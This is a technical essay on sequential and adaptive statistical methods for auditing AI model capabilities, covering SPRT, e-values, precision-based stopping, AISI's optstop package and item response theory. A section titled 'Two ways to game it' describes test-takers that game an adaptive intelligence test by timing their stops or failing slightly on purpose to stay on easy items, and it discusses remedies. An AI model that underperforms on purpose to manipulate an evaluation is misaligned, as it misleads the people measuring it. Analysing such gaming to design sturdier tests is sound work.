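Counting an undecided audit as "below" because the model has not been shown to be dangerous breaks the error guarantee. With 100 queries, an audit of a model whose true rate is 30% reaches the upper boundary only about 60% of the time. If every undecided audit counts as "below", the auditor will clear about 40% of such models instead of the 5% she promised. Counting undecided audits as "above" is just as bad, because it wrongly places about 45% of models with a true rate of 20% above the threshold.

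"Above" verdicts remain valid under a query budget, because cutting runs short can only make false alarms rarer. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) found that a truncated test for website experiments could use a nominal $\alpha$ of 7.7% and still have an actual false-positive rate of 5%. That calibration is specific to the paper's simulated data, so an auditor would have to redo it for her own design.

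Some published procedures deliberately treat an inconclusive result as acceptance of the null hypothesis. *E-valuator* (2025) monitors an agent as it works to test whether its final output will be correct, and accepts the null if the run ends without a rejection. This may be reasonable for a monitor that has to either interrupt the agent or leave it alone, but only the rejections carry an error guarantee.

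A small test can fall far short of a decision. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compares policies for running a language model under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers. For each prompt, Gao replayed recorded outputs from Qwen2.5 models and checked whether each policy had produced a correct answer before the deadline. The leading policy changed from task to task, but the strongest evidence for any difference was an e-value of 3.675, and a single comparison needs 20. In that comparison, the two policies differed on only three of 120 prompts. No betting scheme could have reached 20 with so few differences, because a prompt on which the policies tie leaves the e-value unchanged and one on which they differ can at most double it. Three such prompts therefore give at most 8, and reaching 20 takes at least five, all favouring the same policy. The other 117 prompts took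 just as much computation to run but added no evidence. This result doesn't show that the policies are equally good.

Undecided comparisons are common on public leaderboards too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested nine pairs of neighbouring models and could not tell the two models apart in four pairs with a fixed-sample test, or in five with an anytime-valid test.

An auditor who gets "undecided" can continue if she gets more budget, provided her method allows it. Bhardwaj's framework passes an agent when the lower end of an ordinary confidence interval is above the required rate, here 85%. An agent that passes 45 of 50 trials is undecided, 90 of 100 is still undecided, and 180 of 200 is a pass. Each verdict is valid if its sample size was fixed in advance. But adding trials until the agent passes brings back the problem of repeated looks.

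She can also design for the budget from the outset, aiming only for the best chance of a rejection before it runs out. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that, for two specific rates, the best bets for this goal reproduce the structure of the classical fixed-sample test. With 199 queries, that test's verdict is "above" if the model succeeds at least 50 times. She can stop at the 50th success, since nothing after it can change the verdict, and a model with a 30% success rate gets there after about 167 queries. This saves far fewer queries than Wald's test, but the audit always ends in a decision. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) trains betting rules for the same purpose, though they are somewhat harder to interpret.

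### Stopping for futility

Sometimes she can see well before the end that she is very unlikely to reach a decision of "above". Suppose the budget is 150 queries and the model has cracked 20 of the first 100 programs. The likelihood ratio is 0.076, still above the lower boundary of 0.053. To reach the upper boundary of 19, she would need about 23 successes in the last 50 queries, and even if the true rate is 30%, the chance of that is only about 2%. Statisticians call this chance the conditional power, and stopping because it is too low is called stopping for futility.

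Futility stops cannot raise the false-positive rate, since they never produce an "above" verdict, but they cause some misses because a few of the abandoned audits would have reached "above" if continued. The auditor's verdict here is "undecided", since the likelihood ratio hasn't reached the lower boundary. She can add that the answers so far are 13 times as probable under a rate of 20% as under 30%, which is more informative than the verdict alone.

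Wald's lower boundary is itself a futility rule with a controlled miss rate. The upper boundary's false-positive guarantee partly relies on stopping there, because some of the stopped runs would otherwise have climbed back and crossed the upper boundary. If her test crosses the lower boundary and she continues anyway, the false-positive bound rises to $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. For her test that is 5.3% instead of 5%, but the SPRT-z paper gives the case of $\beta = 20\%$, where it is 6.25%. Raising her upper boundary from 19 to 20 keeps the bound at 5% even if she continues, and barely lengthens the test.

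### The score at the stopping point

Having reached a verdict, she will want to report a success rate as well, and the obvious one is biased. At the upper boundary, the number of successes is almost completely determined by the number of queries. Ignoring the small jump past the boundary, the raw score after $N$ queries is

$$\bar s_N \approx 24.8\% + \frac{5.46}{N}$$

and at the lower boundary it is the same expression with a minus sign. So a model whose true rate is 25% can never stop with a score of 25%. If the audit ends at query 50, the score is about 36% or 14%, and if it ends at query 100, about 30% or 19%. The score only repeats the verdict and the stopping time. For a model at 30%, the average score over many audits comes out at about 33%, since lucky runs stop early and have the most extreme scores.

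A confidence sequence computed on the same answers still has its stated coverage when she stops, so she can report that interval in place of the bare score. If she needs an unbiased estimate, she can set aside money for, say, 100 fresh queries after the verdict and report their average alone. (Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is a different rule, which the next section takes up.)

### Several capabilities from one budget

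Audits usually test more than one capability. If the evaluator runs ten separate tests, each with a 5% error rate, and the model is below the threshold on all ten, the chance of wrongly declaring it above at least one threshold can be as high as 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests, so each capability gets 0.5%.

Lowering the error rates adds fewer queries to a sequential test than it might seem, because the expected length depends on the boundaries only through their logarithms. With both error rates at 0.5%, testing 20% against 30% takes about 204 queries when the truth is 20%, up from 103. A fixed-sample test goes from 199 to about 489. Ten capabilities then take around 2,000 queries with a sequential test instead of 4,900 with a fixed-sample one, and queries left over from a capability that is settled early can go to the ones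 that aren't.

Dividing the error allowance equally, as Bonferroni does, is wasteful once some hypotheses have been rejected. Bhardwaj's framework instead applies Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot-control policies, goes further by using a graph to pass each rejected hypothesis's error allowance to the others. Avoiding this waste matters especially for ranking, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies; 20 policies, for example, give 190 pairs. In Gao's grid of 72 comparisons, plain Bonferroni would have raised the required e-value from 20 to 1,440.

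The evaluator may only need to know whether the model crosses any of the ten thresholds. In that case she can average the ten e-values. If all ten null hypotheses are true, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the average does too, even when the capabilities are closely related. She rejects the hypothesis that the model crosses none of the thresholds when the average reaches 20. One e-value of 200 is enough, as under Bonferroni, but so are two of 100. The test doesn't identify which thresholds the model crosses.

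Multiplying the e-values is more powerful when many capabilities each contribute a little evidence, since ten values of 1.35 multiply to about 20. But it requires independent scores, and a single e-value close to zero can cancel the evidence from the rest. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) worked out how quickly each rule stops and proposed a compromise that puts half the starting wealth on the average and half on the product. In their simulations with 250 streams, when only a few streams deviated from the hypothesis, the average and Bonferroni did well, but the product had not rejected after 1,000 time steps. When 75% of the streams deviated, the product was fastest, crossing its threshold within about 50 steps. The compromise nearly matched the better rule in both cases. It did so again on a medical-imaging model with ten groups of images,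 first when the model's predictions were biased on most groups and then after a correction left only one group biased.

For an auditor on a query budget, the number of queries matters more than the number of steps. Each step in these experiments takes one observation from every stream, so 50 steps with 250 streams is 12,500 queries. When many streams deviate, the number of steps the product needs falls roughly in proportion as streams are added, so the total number of queries stays about the same. When only one capability is over the threshold, most queries go to the others. Bharti and colleagues mention work by Sandoval and co-authors in which the tester picks one stream at a time, which is closer to the position of an auditor who pays for each answer.

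### Ranges in place of two rates

Wald's test needs two specific rates, whereas a regulator may only supply a line. The generalized likelihood ratio handles this by taking the best-fitting value on each side:

$$\Lambda_n = \log \frac{\max_{\theta\ \text{over the line}} L_n(\theta)}{\max_{\theta\ \text{within it}} L_n(\theta)}$$

where $L_n(\theta)$ is the probability of the answers so far if the true value is $\theta$. The difficulty is that choosing the best fit after seeing the answers inflates the ratio, so Wald's boundaries no longer guarantee anything. Take a line at 20%, with nominal error rates of 5% and 20%, which put the upper boundary at 2.77. Two successes at the start give $2\log 5 = 3.22$, and the audit ends in "above" after two queries. Three successes in the first four also suffice. A model at exactly 20% does one or the other 5.3% of the time, so the error allowance is gone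 by the fourth query. Spreading bets over many rates, as in the last section, answers the same question and keeps the guarantee.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use the generalized ratio with those same boundaries and say that they claim no error guarantee. They test whether an auditor needs fewer queries when it sees more than the model's yes-or-no prediction. They audited small neural networks that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, using two standard datasets (ACS and Adult), a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a cap of 4,000 queries. One audit examined the gap between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income. The other examined the same gap among only people who do have a high income. The auditor saw the yes-or-no prediction, the model's probability, or its logit (the raw number from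 which the model calculates the probability). The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for the better-trained network.

| Audit | True gap, in points | Prediction only | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ACS | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Everyone, Adult | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| High earners, ACS | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, mostly undecided |
| High earners, Adult | 7.5 | 2,751, mostly undecided | 2,757, mostly undecided | 2,512, mostly undecided |

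Using logits reduced the number of queries by a factor of two or three in audits of the whole population, but in audits of high earners it helped little or increased the number. Even the reductions are hard to attribute to the extra information alone, because a gap in average logits is a different quantity from a gap in predictions and needs its own tolerance. If that tolerance happens to be further from the true gap, the audit will end sooner for that reason. An auditor with access to richer outputs should therefore first check that those outputs measure the quantity the rule concerns.

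The last row also shows a problem with likelihoods that ignore the size of the pool. On Adult there were only 3,362 high earners to query. With predictions alone, the sequential audit was undecided in 16 of 20 runs. A fixed-sample audit was right every time, but only because it queried all 3,362 and the correct answer was defined as the gap among those same people. The 16 undecided runs had also queried the whole pool, so the auditor knew the gap exactly. The test still returned "undecided" because its formula treated the answers as independent draws from an infinite population.

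## Stopping when the score is precise enough

Knowing whether a model's success rate is above or below a threshold may be enough to decide whether to release it, but many auditors have to publish the rate itself. The natural rule is to choose a target width and keep sending queries until the interval is narrower than that. Statisticians call the result a fixed-width interval because the auditor chooses the width in advance, while the number of queries depends on the answers.

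### How many queries a target takes

For the ordinary 95% interval to have a half-width of $d$, the evaluator needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2 p(1-p)$$

queries, where $p$ is the model's true success rate. For a half-width of 5 percentage points, that is 385 items at 50% accuracy, 246 at 80% and 139 at 90%. If she has to fix the number beforehand and knows nothing about the model, she must budget for 385. A rule that reacts to the answers would save 64% of them on a model that turns out to be 90% accurate.

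She doesn't know $p$, so she has to use the score so far. As with the asymptotic sequences, the interval has zero width if every answer so far is correct, and under this rule that ends the audit. Even if she requires at least 20 answers, a model with 90% accuracy has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

*Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei, 2017) describes a simple fix due to Frey. For a half-width of 5 points, the auditor adds six imaginary successes and six imaginary failures when estimating the variance, and uses an error level of 4.33% instead of 5%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.02. She then needs 91 answers even from a flawless model, and never more than 409. The final interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true success rate.

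This correction is small compared with the effect of repeated looks in the first section, where ten looks raised a 5% error rate to 19%. The evaluator there stopped because the score was far from 50%, whereas here she stops because the interval is narrow. The interval's width depends on the score only through $\bar s(1-\bar s)$, which stays between 0.24 and 0.25 as the score goes from 40% to 60%. For a model in that range, she therefore stops at almost the same query whatever the answers are. The rule is mostly a problem near 0% and 100%, where a chance run of identical answers narrows the interval too soon.

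That explains why two papers can seem to disagree. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) calls it a fundamental flaw to assume that an ordinary interval keeps its confidence level when sampling stops at a target width. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that the same procedure is valid asymptotically. Frey's error levels are consistent with both papers. They are 3.56% for a half-width of 10 points, 4.33% for 5 points and 4.87% for 1 point, so the correction gets smaller as the target gets tighter.

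Yaacoub and colleagues also computed the best possible rule for a model whose accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one example with a half-width of 5 points, the rule always stops between query 59 and query 561. When they tuned several methods to give at least 95% coverage at every success rate, a fixed sample needed up to almost eight times as many queries as their rule. Frey's rule needed about as many as theirs at most success rates, but nearly twice as many close to 0% and 100%.

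### Which interval to watch

The evaluator could instead apply the rule to a confidence sequence or a Bayesian credible interval. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and uses the answers to update it to a *posterior*. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The table shows roughly how many queries each method takes to reach a half-width of 5 points.

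| Interval | True rate 50% | True rate 90% | What the 95% refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no correction | 385 | 139 | this stopping rule, for very narrow targets only |
| Credible, all rates equally likely beforehand | 382 | 142 | an average over the prior |
| Frey's rule | 408 | 180 | this stopping rule, at every true rate |
| Confidence sequence, normal mixture | 920 | 920 | any stopping rule, at every true rate |
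| Confidence sequence, evenly spread bets | 1,260 | 455 | any stopping rule, at every true rate |

The normal mixture is a poor choice here. Its width depends only on the number of queries, so she knows before she starts that she'll stop at about query 920. She might as well fix the sample size and use Hoeffding's interval, which needs only 738. The evenly spread bets adapt to the score, but they take about three times as many queries as the ordinary interval. In exchange, she can also stop for reasons other than width, for example because the early results look alarming. If she is sure she'll stop on width alone, Frey's rule is enough.

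### How optstop works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released a free Python package for this kind of stopping, optstop, in August 2026. It works with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The auditor divides her evaluation into groups, typically one for each pairing of a model with a task, and sets a target width $\delta$. The default is a 97% credible interval, so $\delta = 0.05$ means precision to within 2.5 points either way. The package requires a random order of items and answers that are exchangeable within a group, meaning that their order carries no information. (A model that changes during the audit breaks this condition, as a later section explains.)

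For pass-or-fail scores, the package runs two models at once. The first covers repeated tries at a single item. After $s$ successes in $n$ tries, it models the item's chance of success with a beta distribution (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1), using a weak prior that is centred on the item's own score and whose weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{-n/10}$. Once the item's interval is narrower than its threshold, the package stops repeating that item.

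In practice, this rule can hardly ever stop a pass-or-fail item at a threshold of 0.05. An item that the model gets right ten times out of ten still has an interval about 25 points wide, and it would need nearly 60 unanimous answers to get below 5 points. With ten repeats per item, the savings have to come from the second model, which covers the whole group:

$$\log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} = \mu + \sigma z_i, \qquad s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i)$$

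Here $\theta_i$ is the success chance on item $i$, $\mu$ sets the group's level, $\sigma$ sets how much items differ, and $z_i$ is item $i$'s deviation, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prior for $\mu$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, which puts about 95% of the probability on typical success rates between 5% and 95%. The prior for $\sigma$ is exponential with mean 1. Because all items share $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the estimate for an item with only two answers also uses information from the other items. At regular intervals, the package draws samples from the posterior, averages the $\theta_i$ in each sample, and computes the credible interval for that average. It stops querying the group when the interval is narrower than $\delta$.

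For rubric grades, the package tracks the most common grade instead of the mean. It stops once it has determined that grade or measured how spread out the grades are. For continuous scores, it fits a group model similar to the one above to the items' average scores.

The package has a fallback for groups that can't reach the target in reasonable time. It fits a straight line to the last 15 interval widths and stops if the slope is almost zero and not getting steeper. An interval's width shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, so the curve flattens while the interval is still wide and more data would still narrow it. AISI's *Optimal stopping* therefore overstates the case when it describes the flat slope as the point where more data would add nothing. An auditor who stops this way should report the width she reached. Pilditch tested the fallback only with a slope threshold 100 times looser than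 the default, and with default settings it would not have stopped any of the main test runs.

### Nine test runs

Pilditch tested the package on three kinds of score at three levels of performance. Each of the nine runs used about 200 items, repeated ten times, and a 97% credible interval with a target width of 0.05. Every run continued to the end, and the package recorded where it would have stopped. The pass-or-fail runs used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems (about 5% correct) and GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond (50%) and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (83%). The other six runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks, with its answers cut to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens to vary the quality.

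| Share of queries saved | Low performance | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 84% | 59% | 77% |
| Rubric grade, 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Continuous | 97% | 93% | 95% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the stopped score differed from the full-run score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. A plain average of the same number of randomly chosen answers would have been about as close, and closer on continuous scores, where it would have differed by at most 0.003. The package's benefit is therefore in choosing when to stop, and an auditor can still report the plain average.

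The savings are relative to a plan with ten repeats per item. Five of the nine runs went through all the items at least once before stopping, and the GPQA run took 815 queries for 198 questions. An auditor who had planned one try per question would have saved nothing on those five. The savings on rubric grades also depend on the order of the items, and rose to between 96% and 97% when Pilditch replayed the same data in 15 random orders.

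To check for bias, Pilditch compared the stopped and full scores item by item. The scores were equivalent within the chosen margin (2 points for pass-or-fail and continuous scores) in six runs, and the result was inconclusive in three. In a pooled analysis, the average effect of stopping was 0.0003. This is good evidence that stopping doesn't raise or lower scores overall, but it doesn't establish how close any single stopped score is to the full score, because deviations in opposite directions cancel in an average.

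### What the interval covers

The GPQA run stopped after 815 answers to 198 questions, whereas an ordinary 97% interval with a half-width of 2.5 points takes 1,884 fresh questions at 50% accuracy. The package could stop this early because its interval is for the average chance of success on the questions tested. Pilditch calls this quantity the population mean, but the formula ignores the uncertainty from which questions happened to be included. Based on the stopping point, randomness in answers to the same question made up an estimated 0.11 of the total variance of 0.25 in this run, and differences between questions made up the other 0.14. The 97% interval for accuracy on similar questions should therefore be about ±6 points, not ±2.5.

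The simulations in Pilditch's appendix show the same gap. They drew each item's success chance at random around a known population rate, gave each item ten tries, and checked how often a 94% credible interval contained that rate. It did so about 80% of the time. Early stopping can't be the cause, because these simulations had none. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples and moderate differences between items. A more specific explanation is that the interval ignores the variance from the choice of items. In this set-up, that variance exactly equals the variance from answering noise, so ignoring it would make the interval too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt2$. This predicts coverage of 82% and an average width of 7.1 points, close to the simulated 80% and 7.0 points.

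An auditor who wants the population rate can avoid this problem by averaging the tries for each item and computing an ordinary standard error from those averages. This standard error includes both sources of variation.

The simulated coverage was zero when the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%. The package limits every item's chance of success to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so its interval can't contain either extreme.

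### Caution near zero

When a model fails nearly every time, the interval narrows quickly, and a width rule may stop before the first rare success. To prevent this, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target if the estimated success rate is below 1%. This is equivalent to lowering a target of 0.05 to 0.01. The fallback's slope threshold also becomes five times stricter.

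Pilditch tested this on simulated data with an intended success rate of 1%, in which 0.65% of the answers were successes. The package stopped after 120 queries and estimated 2.7% without the caution, compared with 910 queries and an estimate of 0.8% with it. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 queries for little gain. The extra queries matter because a model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 30% chance of failing all of the first 120, but only about a one in 10,000 chance of failing all of the first 910.

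However, the test turned the caution on below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. The run without the caution stopped with an estimate of 2.7%. If the package compares that estimate with the threshold, the default setting would never have turned the caution on, and the audit would have ended at query 120. An auditor looking for rare successes should raise the threshold well above the rate she hopes to detect.

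### New items or repeats

The first section showed that new items beat repeats for estimating population accuracy when both cost the same. Often they don't. Suppose each new item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ to prepare and each query costs $c_{\text{query}}$. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives the best number of tries per item:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{query}}}}$$

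With Miller's even spread of difficulty, answering noise is twice the item variance. If the evaluator pays \$1,600 to write and check a new vulnerable program and \$200 per attempt, she should make four attempts at each program, or just one if new programs are free.

Without new items, she may be unable to reach the target. With the same spread of difficulty, 200 items can't bring the half-width for population accuracy below 4.0 points, however often she repeats them. A rule that stops only at 2.5 points would therefore use up the whole budget.

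To estimate accuracy on a fixed pool, the auditor should query every item once before repeating any, and then repeat the items on which the model is least consistent. The best number of tries for an item is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the model's chance of success on it. She has to estimate that chance from the answers, which can bias the score. For example, if she tries each item twice and adds two more tries only when the first two disagree, an item with a success chance of 80% gets an average score of 84.8%, because testing stops whenever the first two tries both succeed. Hard items are biased downward, but the biases cancel only if the pool is evenly balanced between easy and hard items. She can avoid the bias by using the first two tries only to decide how many more each item gets, giving every item at least one more, and computing the score from the later tries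 alone.

Two tries per item are also enough to measure the answering noise, which she needs for the narrower interval on a fixed pool. The average noise variance is half the share of items on which the two tries disagree. If they disagree on 30% of items, the variance is 0.15.

### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Pilditch justifies stopping at any time by the stopping rule principle, under which a posterior depends only on the prior and the answers. A stopping rule based on the answers either stops at a given run of answers or doesn't, whatever the model's true success rate. It therefore multiplies the probability of that run by the same factor under every rate, and the factor cancels in Bayes' theorem. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* makes this argument for the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses, and adds that a frequentist must take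 the stopping rule into account.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder illustrated the Bayesian view of early stopping with simulations in 2014. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (De Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated them. Half of the 40,000 simulated experiments had a true mean of zero, and the other half had a mean drawn from the prior used to compute the odds. Each experiment ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other, so the odds remained accurate despite early stopping.

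De Heide and Grünwald then ran a similar test, but fixed the true mean at a single plausible value instead of drawing it from the prior. The reported odds were still roughly right with a fixed sample size, but with early stopping they were on average much too high. They use "prior calibration" for the property that Rouder checked and "strong calibration" for the one that failed.

Suppose an evaluator considers all success rates equally likely beforehand and stops as soon as her 95% credible interval excludes 50%. If she audits many models whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 95% of her intervals will be right. But if a model's true rate is exactly 50% and she has no limit on queries, she will eventually stop with an interval that excludes it, so coverage at that rate is zero. This doesn't affect the average because her prior gives that exact rate no weight. If she checks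 only ten times over 400 queries, her interval will wrongly exclude 50% about one time in five, as with ordinary intervals.

How much this matters depends on whether she believes her prior. Most priors in practice are defaults chosen for convenience. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for success rates, makes rates within one percentage point of 0% or 100% about ten times as probable as rates within one point of 50%. In the published version of *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald report asking several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would bet on those odds, and most refused. Jeffreys' prior also changes with the stopping rule, so it can't support a claim that the stopping rule is irrelevant. The prior that optstop uses for a single item depends on the answers, and Pilditch concedes that the principle doesn't strictly apply there. It does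 apply to the group model, whose prior is fixed, but that prior is still a default.

The two schools can agree on tests of a single value. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor against "the rate is 50%" equals the evaluator's wealth from the evenly spread bets, so rejecting when it reaches 20 has the same error guarantee. The schools differ in which rates they include in an interval. After 230 successes in 400, the credible interval runs from 52.6% to 62.3% and contains the most probable rates, which together have a 95% probability. The confidence sequence runs from 49.0% to 65.7% and contains every rate with a Bayes factor below 20 against it.

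The Bayesian guarantee suits an institute that audits many models and has past results to build its prior from. The institute then knows how often its intervals contain the true accuracy across all its audits. A developer whose model is at a regulatory threshold, or a regulator who doesn't share the auditor's prior, needs guaranteed coverage at that model's actual accuracy. The two guarantees differ little for a rule that stops on width alone, unless accuracy is near 0% or 100%, but they differ a great deal for a rule that stops when the interval clears a threshold.

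An auditor who prefers a Bayesian method can check how it performs at rates near her threshold before she sends the first query. Yaacoub and colleagues give a recursion that works backwards from the last possible query to calculate the exact coverage and average number of queries at any true rate. It applies to any rule that caps the number of queries and depends only on the number of successes so far.

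## Matching item difficulty to the model

The methods so far draw items at random, so the evaluator spends many of her queries on programs that the model is almost certain to crack or almost certain to fail. She learns little from answers she could have predicted. Programs near the limit of the model's ability are more useful for measuring how capable it is, but she can only find that limit from the model's answers. An adaptive test uses earlier answers to choose the next item.

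### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an extreme version, a single test for people, animals and machines of any ability and speed. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which is meant to become more accurate the longer the test runs. Unlike "anytime-valid", the term "anytime" here does not imply a guarantee about the error.

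Each item is a small interactive environment in which the test-taker repeatedly observes, acts, and receives a reward between −1 and 1. The examiner only uses environments in which random actions earn zero on average. An environment's complexity depends on the length of the shortest program that generates it and on how long that program takes to respond, so the examiner can calculate the complexity without testing anyone.

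The test starts at complexity level $\xi = 1$ with a time slot $\tau$ of one microsecond. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick an unused environment with complexity between $\xi - 1$ and $\xi$. If there are none left, raise $\xi$ by 1 and try again.
2. Let the test-taker interact with it until the slot ends, and record the average reward $R$.
3. Multiply $\xi$ by $1 + R/2$.
4. Multiply $\tau$ by 1.5.

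A reward of 1 raises the complexity by 50%, and a reward of −1 halves it. The slot gets longer regardless of the reward. Whenever the test stops, the score is the average of the recorded rewards.

This schedule reaches the right timescale quickly. The slot first exceeds one second in round 36, about three seconds into the test. But a person who needs a second to react will have earned zero in all 35 earlier rounds, and those zeros count towards the average. Precision also improves slowly with testing time. An hour is enough for 52 rounds, and ten hours for only 58, so the error from the random draw of environments hardly shrinks, although the longer slots give the test-taker more time to learn each environment.

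### Two ways to game it

A test-taker could exploit the averaging by acting at random until its average reward is positive, then doing nothing for the rest of the slot. This is the sampling to a foregone conclusion described in the first section, except that here the test-taker decides when to stop. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) had already examined agents that control their timing in this way.

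The remedy is to count fewer actions the longer the test-taker has been idle. If it takes $n$ actions in a slot of length $\tau$, the last at time $t$, only the first $n^* = \lfloor n\,t/\tau \rfloor$ count. For example, if it takes 100 actions in the first 10 seconds of a 100-second slot and then stops, only the first 10 count. A test-taker that stops as soon as its total is positive gains nothing, because its total was zero or negative at every earlier point.

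Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also foresaw a test-taker that fails slightly on purpose. If any negative reward lowered the complexity level by a fixed step, the test-taker could earn almost 1 on an easy environment, take −0.01 on the next one to get back to the easy ones, and repeat. It would average about 0.5 without ever facing anything hard. They therefore made the change in complexity proportional to the reward, so a reward of −0.01 lowers the level by only half a percent.

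A system that sometimes fails deliberately can still earn a small positive average reward. Twelve rewards of 1 and seven of −1, for example, average 0.26 and leave the level almost unchanged. An honest test-taker can't do better once its level has stopped rising, because any series of rewards that leaves the level unchanged averages between 0 and 0.26. The score therefore can't distinguish a strong system on hard environments from a weak one on easy environments. The ban on repeating environments, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe introduced to prevent memorization, is a better protection because simple environments run out and the level then has to rise.

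Researchers left the adaptation out of the tests they ran. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a prototype to people and to a program. *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, an anYnt project web page about the research behind these trials, identifies the program as Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. The people and the program did the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people did not clearly do better. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) list possible reasons, including simple patterns, a narrow class of environments and the missing adaptation, and conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. Since the prototype wasn't adaptive, the trials provide no evidence about the algorithm above or its remedies.

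### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The average reward fails as a score because it ignores how hard the environments were. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, includes difficulty in the calculation of the score. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the test-taker an ability $\theta$, and gives each item a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The chance of success is

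$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination determines how quickly the chance changes around that point. If a model's ability is one unit above a program's difficulty, it cracks the program 73% of the time when $a = 1$ and 82% of the time when $a = 1.5$. By convention, ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the test-takers used to set up the scale.

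To calibrate the scale, the test's designers collect answers from many test-takers and fit $a$ and $b$ for every item. Difficulty is therefore relative to those test-takers, whereas the complexity of an environment in the anytime test is not. But complexity is only a rough guide to difficulty because, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out, some complex environments contain an easy way to earn high rewards.

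The *Fisher information* of an item measures how much one answer narrows down the ability:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta))$$

It is largest when $P$ is 50%. This may look odd, because a success rate near 50% gave the widest intervals in earlier sections. The difference is that the evaluator now wants the ability, and has to infer it from the success rate. After $n$ answers to items with the same curve, the error in the observed rate is about $\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}$. The rate changes by $aP(1-P)$ for each unit of ability. Dividing the first by the second gives the error in ability:

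$$\frac{1}{a\sqrt{n\,P(1-P)}}$$

This is one over the square root of the total information. Near 50% the rate is noisier, but it also changes much faster with ability, and the second effect is stronger. For items with different curves, the information simply adds up:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i(\theta)}}$$

For a standard error of 0.3, the evaluator needs total information of $1/0.3^2$, or about 11.1. A perfectly matched item contributes 0.25 if $a = 1$ and 0.5625 if $a = 1.5$, so she needs 45 items in the first case and 20 in the second. The table shows how the number grows when the items are too easy or too hard.

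| Gap between ability and difficulty | Items needed, $a = 1$ | Items needed, $a = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 20 |
| 1 | 57 | 34 |
| 2 | 106 | 110 |
| 3 | 246 | 455 |

High discrimination helps only when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. At a gap of 3, the more discriminating items are less informative, because the model's answers to them are almost completely predictable.

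Adaptive tests can be very short partly because their usual targets, standard errors of around 0.3, are not very precise. On a matched item with $a = 1$, a standard error of 0.3 corresponds to 7.5 percentage points in the probability of success. A success rate estimated from 45 yes-or-no answers has the same standard error when the true rate is 50%.

*Computerized adaptive testing* applies the formulas in a loop. The program starts with a guess at the ability, usually 0, and sends the item with the most information at that ability. It then updates the estimate from all the answers so far and recalculates the standard error. It repeats these steps with the new estimate until the standard error is below a target. The estimate is often the mean of a Bayesian posterior, so the stopping rule is related to the Bayesian precision rules in the last section.

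### Adaptive tests of language models

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the medical knowledge of 38 models with 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam for medical students. The questions were calibrated on the answers of more than 40,000 students. They are not public, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Each model answered every question and separately took an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of 0.316.

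The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the bank. It reduced the average testing time from almost seven hours to about eight minutes per model. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

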